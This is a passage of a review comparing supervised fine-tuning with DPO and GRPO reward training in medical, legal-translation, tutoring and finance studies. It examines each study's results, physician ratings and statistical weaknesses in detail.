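Professionals should compare the outputs without knowing which model wrote them. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), two researchers in clinical text generation compared 50 pairs of summaries with the models' names and the automatic scores hidden. Each reader saw each model's summary first equally often, and the two readers saw each pair in opposite orders, so any bias toward the first summary would cancel out.

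Which system wins can also depend on the question the judge is given. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a language model compared two systems' summaries of 200 hospital stays. One question was about supported facts that the summaries left out, and another was about supported facts that they added. Both questions had a clear winner in 135 cases, and in 102 of those (75.6%) the two winners were different. The systems were nearly level on overall quality, with 86 wins to 77 and 37 ties. The medical rubric experiments showed that it also matters whether the judges can see the training rubric.

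Finally, a comparison needs enough rare cases. A random sample of 100 patients has a 37% chance of including no one with a condition that affects 1% of patients.

### Infertility treatment

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare an imitation-trained model with a reward-trained one. The study used 8,201 records from one Chinese hospital. Given a patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound report and history, each model had to name the type of infertility, make an initial diagnosis, and choose a fertility treatment, a drug regimen to stimulate the ovaries and a starting dose. It also had to explain its decisions. Writing thousands of explanations by hand would have cost too much, so a language model wrote them for the training data, guided by six cases with reasoning prepared by two expert physicians.

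The researchers fine-tuned OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model, on 80% of the records. They then trained that SFT model further with DPO or GRPO on 1,678 cases chosen to include rare treatments and frequent mistakes. DPO used the reference answer as the preferred text and the SFT model's own answer as the rejected text. The fourth method, in-context learning, added written treatment guidance to the SFT model's prompt without changing the model.

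The GRPO reward was a weighted sum of four scores:

$$r = 0.2\,T + 0.3\,S + 0.3\,R + 0.2\,D$$

T, S and R are 1 if the infertility type, treatment and drug regimen match the record, and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the dose is within 25 units of the recorded one, 0.5 if it is within 50, and 0 beyond that. The quality of the plan's explanation does not affect the score. A plan with the right type and treatment, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 units off scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6.

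| Measure | SFT | In-context learning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (type, treatment, regimen) | 76.69% | 75.01% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| Treatment | 73.81% | 74.76% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Drug regimen | 63.70% | 59.44% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| At least one correct diagnosis | 87.45% | 87.21% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| All correct diagnoses | 16.08% | 16.09% | 4.63% | 20.32% |
| Average error in dose (units) | 43.88 | 48.38 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

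GRPO's average accuracy was 0.45 points higher than SFT's, or roughly 11 of 2,460 decisions (about 820 test patients with three decisions each). GRPO got about 22 more treatments right than SFT, but about 11 more regimens wrong. Liu and colleagues did not test these figures for significance.

The regimen scores also reflect little skill. SFT's macro-F1 on regimens, which weights all 12 equally, was only 7.75%. If a model gave every patient the most common regimen and was right 63% of the time, it would score about 6.5%.

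DPO did about as well as the others on the three main decisions but failed badly on the initial diagnosis. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the long explanations, where the preferred and rejected answers share much of their text, so the few words that matter have little influence on the loss. Shared wording can also lead DPO to make the preferred text less likely. Either problem could explain why DPO failed on the longest free-text field, but the study doesn't test for them.

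#### What the doctors chose

A panel of reproductive-medicine physicians then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each answer came from. They rated the SFT and GRPO answers from 1 to 5.

| Quality | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Feasibility of the treatment | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Answers with irrelevant or invented content | 18.6% | 15.0% |

They also picked the best of three answers, the third of which was generated from the original physicians' plan. They chose the SFT answer in 51.2% of cases, the GRPO answer in 26.2% and the answer from the original plan in 22.7%.

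The differences in ratings are small. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the spread of the differences, was 0.22 for reasoning and 0.25 for feasibility. If the differences follow a normal curve, a d of 0.25 means the SFT answer got the higher feasibility rating in about 60% of cases.

The paper also gives two sets of p-values. The abstract reports 0.035 for reasoning and 0.019 for feasibility, while the results section reports 0.033 and 0.015, or 0.048 and 0.045 after correction for testing several qualities. The difference matters because the results are close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The same correction would raise both of the abstract's figures to about 0.053, above that threshold.

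GRPO's effect also varied between treatments. It slightly improved the F1 score for in vitro fertilisation (0.924 to 0.926) and for treatment with genetic testing of embryos (0.921 to 0.934). But it lowered the score from 0.721 to 0.687 for ICSI, in which a technician injects a single sperm into the egg. The model chose the right treatment for 52 of the 96 standard ICSI patients (54.2%), down from 61 (63.5%).

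The largest gain, 20.9 points of F1, was in embryo testing for single-gene disorders. The percentages correspond to 10 patients out of 16 instead of 7, so the gain comes from only three patients. For a hybrid of standard fertilisation and ICSI, GRPO got no cases right and SFT got one in 16, even though 25 hand-picked cases had been added to the training data.

### Is there an alignment paradox?

Liu and colleagues call their result an "alignment paradox", in which optimisation makes a model more accurate but clinicians trust it less. Several simpler explanations also fit the data.

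The most obvious reason, which Liu and colleagues suggest, is that the reward never scored the explanations. If that is the reason, the doctors noticed something the reward left out, which is not paradoxical.

That explanation is incomplete, because the reward also left out the initial diagnosis, yet GRPO improved it. The doctors also rated GRPO's treatments as slightly less feasible, even though the reward scored treatment. A less convincing explanation may have made the same treatment look less feasible, but the doctors' ratings can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the treatment itself.

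Accuracy may also have been a poor guide to quality in this study, because it measured agreement with the plan in the record. Of the three answers, the doctors picked the one based on that plan least often. A model that reproduces such plans more faithfully has no particular reason to please them. (The recorded plan may have lost partly because of how it was presented, so its 22.7% isn't a verdict on the original physicians.)

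GRPO also received extra training on a set with many rare and difficult cases, and the study has no model that received more SFT on that set. The losses on ICSI could therefore come from the change in the mix of patients as easily as from the reward. When building the extra data, the researchers collected the SFT model's answers on both the training and test sets, so the data may include some test cases. That would have inflated the accuracy of both GRPO and DPO.

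The accuracy gain was also so small that doctors could hardly have noticed it. They saw no significant difference in diagnosis, and nobody asked them whether they trusted either model. The study is decent evidence that doctors can prefer the model with the lower automatic score, but weak evidence that reward optimisation itself damages clinical reasoning.

#### A radiology study with the opposite result

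If the missing-criterion explanation is right, the preference should reverse when SFT neglects the explanations and the reward encourages them. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*. They trained three small models to list the diseases mentioned in a radiology report. For SFT they used 2,000 reports with GPT-4o's disease labels and no reasoning, after which the Llama model stopped explaining its answers. They then ran GRPO with a reward for correct labels and for a format that had to include some reasoning.

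Two radiologists compared the reasoning on 50 reports, in shuffled order. One preferred the GRPO version 30 times and the SFT version 17 times. The other preferred GRPO 18 times and SFT 11 times. If the radiologists had no real preference, splits at least this uneven would occur about 8% and 26% of the time, respectively, so this is only weak evidence for GRPO.

Wei and colleagues also tried more SFT on 200 reports with written reasoning. This produced stronger reasoning than GRPO by their automatic measures, although GRPO was generally better at naming the diseases. In both studies, the better explanations came from the method whose training had included good explanations, which seems to have mattered more than whether the method used imitation or a reward.

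### SFT and DPO on five clinical tasks

DPO did badly on diagnosis in the infertility study but has done well elsewhere. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with DPO on four tasks, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The 2024 preprint by Savage and colleagues also reports a fifth task, using three laboratory values to work out why a patient's sodium was low. DPO started from the best SFT model each time. The table gives scores before fine-tuning, after SFT and after DPO.

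| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting urinary infections in short descriptions (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Explaining low sodium from laboratory values (F1) | 0.18, 0.18, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.16, 0.16 |
| Answering open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Deciding who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.58, 0.66 |
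| Deciding whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

The journal article reports Mistral's SFT score on deciding who should answer a message as 0.52 in its abstract but 0.58 in its results section. DPO's lead is therefore either 0.14 or 0.08.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was enough for identifying urinary infections, a task that follows a strict rule. Direct preference optimization (DPO) improved on SFT for both Llama and Mistral in answering exam questions, writing summaries and deciding who should respond. In judging urgency, it helped Llama but not Mistral. The exam result is the most convincing because at least two physicians graded every answer and agreed 97.2% of the time. The summary result is less convincing because GPT-4 graded the summaries and had also written the ones the models trained on.

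Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while DPO gives the model a deeper understanding by showing it wrong answers as well as right ones. This doesn't explain the triage results well, because each message had only two possible labels, so showing the model the wrong one added no information. DPO's gain on triage must have come from how it uses the labels or from the extra training.

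The sodium task also fits the theory poorly, because it follows a pattern in the numbers that neither method learned. If the F1 score is an average over the three possible diagnoses, a model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would score about 0.17.

DPO took two to four times as many compute hours as SFT, on top of the SFT it started from. More SFT may not have helped, because the researchers had already stopped each run where its error on held-out data levelled off. But they tried three strengths of the DPO constraint, which gave them more settings to choose from for DPO. Someone with a few thousand examples and a task like sorting messages has good reason to try DPO after SFT, whatever explains its advantage.

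### Swiss legal translation

Outside medicine, the clearest result in favour of a reward comes from *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026), which trained three models to translate Swiss laws. One version used SFT on the official translations alone ("simple SFT"), and another used SFT on translations with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written. The third used GRPO to reward the model for reasoning before translating and for a high ChrF score, which measures how much a translation overlaps with the official one in short strings of characters.

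The table gives scores on COMET, a neural measure of translation quality that was not part of the reward.

| Model | Original | Simple SFT | SFT with reasoning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.05 | 76.47 | 69.88 | 79.47 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 77.99 | 77.25 | 76.88 | 81.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.49 | 82.45 | 79.02 | 83.08 |

GRPO also came first on the three other measures for all three models. Word overlap was the reward, so scoring by it favours GRPO, which is the reverse of the usual bias. But copied strings alone can't explain GRPO's lead on COMET and another neural measure.

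The weakness of this comparison is that GRPO beat a version of imitation that wasn't working. Simple SFT left all three models scoring slightly worse on COMET than before. One possible reason is that nearly all the training data was translation into French or Italian. Only 193 of the 18,981 sentence pairs were into English, although the test also included translation into English. GRPO improved the models using the same data, so it at least did less harm, which fits the evidence that training on a model's own text limits forgetting.

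The reward is also hard to defend as a measure of legal quality. A legal expert scored 240 translations from 1 to 10, and those scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with ChrF. COMET had the highest correlation, 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the expert's scores. An and colleagues used the expert to check the metrics and did not report which training method the expert preferred, so it is unclear whether a Swiss lawyer would notice that GRPO's translations are closer to the official ones.

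They conclude that the benefit shrinks as models get larger, but the evidence for this is thin. GRPO raised COMET by 2.4 points for the 4B model, 3.5 for the 9B model and 0.6 for the 12B model, so the trend depends on the 12B model, which comes from a different family and was already better at the start.

### Tumour boards, teaching and finance

Several other 2026 studies meet some of the requirements for a fair comparison. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) uses recorded meetings in which specialists from different fields decide how to treat a cancer patient. It trained a three-billion-parameter model to imitate the discussions and conclusions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then added reinforcement learning on the same cases. On 184 test cases, the score for agreement with the board's conclusion rose from 1.58 to 1.67 after SFT and 1.86 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where an unreadable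 answer scores 1. SFT did the most to make answers readable, cutting malformed ones from 22 to 3. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores for choice of therapy (1.78 to 1.95) and surgical plan (2.42 to 2.69), but the score for matching patients to clinical trials fell from 1.89 to 1.84. In KlinikeBench's simulated consultations, by contrast, neither reward clearly improved on SFT.

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, trained tutoring models to respond to pupils' solutions, first with SFT and then with DPO. GPT-5 checked whether the replies were factually correct. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that saw only the conversation, the share of factually correct replies rose from 11.7% to 43.1% after SFT, then fell to 32.9% after DPO. Nearly all of the fall was in replies to pupils who had solved the problem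 correctly, where the share dropped from 60.7% to 40.5%. It stayed at about 24% for pupils who had made a mistake.

A likely reason is that Petukhova and colleagues built their preference pairs only from wrong solutions, so DPO may have taught the model to look for a mistake in every answer. When the prompt stated whether the pupil was right, DPO did slightly better than SFT (58.3% against 56.1%). GPT-5 also wrote many of the replies that the models learned from, so a teacher might mark the models differently.

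*EduDial* (2025) compared SFT, DPO and the two combined for training a model to teach through dialogue. SFT mainly improved the model's questioning, while DPO mainly improved its adaptability and its handling of pupils' thinking. Automatic ratings agreed well with experts' ratings on explicit criteria but less well on the quality of the interaction, which is arguably the most important thing to know about a tutor.

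The evaluations that used the most professionals did not compare reward training with imitation. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations. Board-certified clinicians preferred the resulting model to the same model before this training in 87.6% of 97 blinded cases, but imitating good consultations might have worked as well. The *ConvoLearn* (2026) evaluation included no reward-trained tutor. In it, 31 certified teachers rated a seven-billion-parameter tutor trained by imitation at 3.49 out of 5, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 3.56 and below Gemini 2.0 Flash at 3.82.

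There is even less evidence from finance. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) reports that its model beat commercial models on both a judge's rubric and a statistical estimate of how much the advice would raise profits. The two measures ranked the other models differently. The paper leaves evaluation by financial experts to future work.

### The comparisons side by side

The table includes only studies that compare an imitation-trained model with one trained on rewards or preferences.

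| Task | Methods | Who judged | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility treatment (Liu and colleagues) | SFT; SFT then GRPO | Physicians, blinded, 100 cases | SFT chosen in 51.2% of cases, GRPO in 26.2% | Reward ignored explanations; no extra SFT on the same cases |
| Reasoning about radiology reports (Wei and colleagues) | SFT on labels; the same, then GRPO | Two radiologists, 50 reports | GRPO preferred 30–17 and 18–11 | SFT had no reasoning to imitate |
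| Medical exam questions (Savage and colleagues) | SFT; SFT then DPO | At least two physicians per answer | DPO higher by 7 to 8 points | DPO model had more training |
| Sorting patients' messages (Savage and colleagues) | SFT; SFT then DPO | One physician's labels | DPO better in three of four tests | Same physician labelled training and test messages |
| Swiss legal translation (An and colleagues) | SFT; GRPO | Automatic metrics | GRPO better for all three models | SFT did worse than no training; reward hardly tracked the expert's scores |
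| Tumour-board decisions (*OpenTumorBoard*) | SFT; SFT then reinforcement learning | Scores against the boards' decisions | 1.67 for SFT, 1.86 after reinforcement learning | One small model |
| Maths tutoring (Petukhova and colleagues) | SFT; SFT then DPO | GPT-5 | DPO worse or slightly better, depending on the prompt | Preference pairs covered only wrong solutions |
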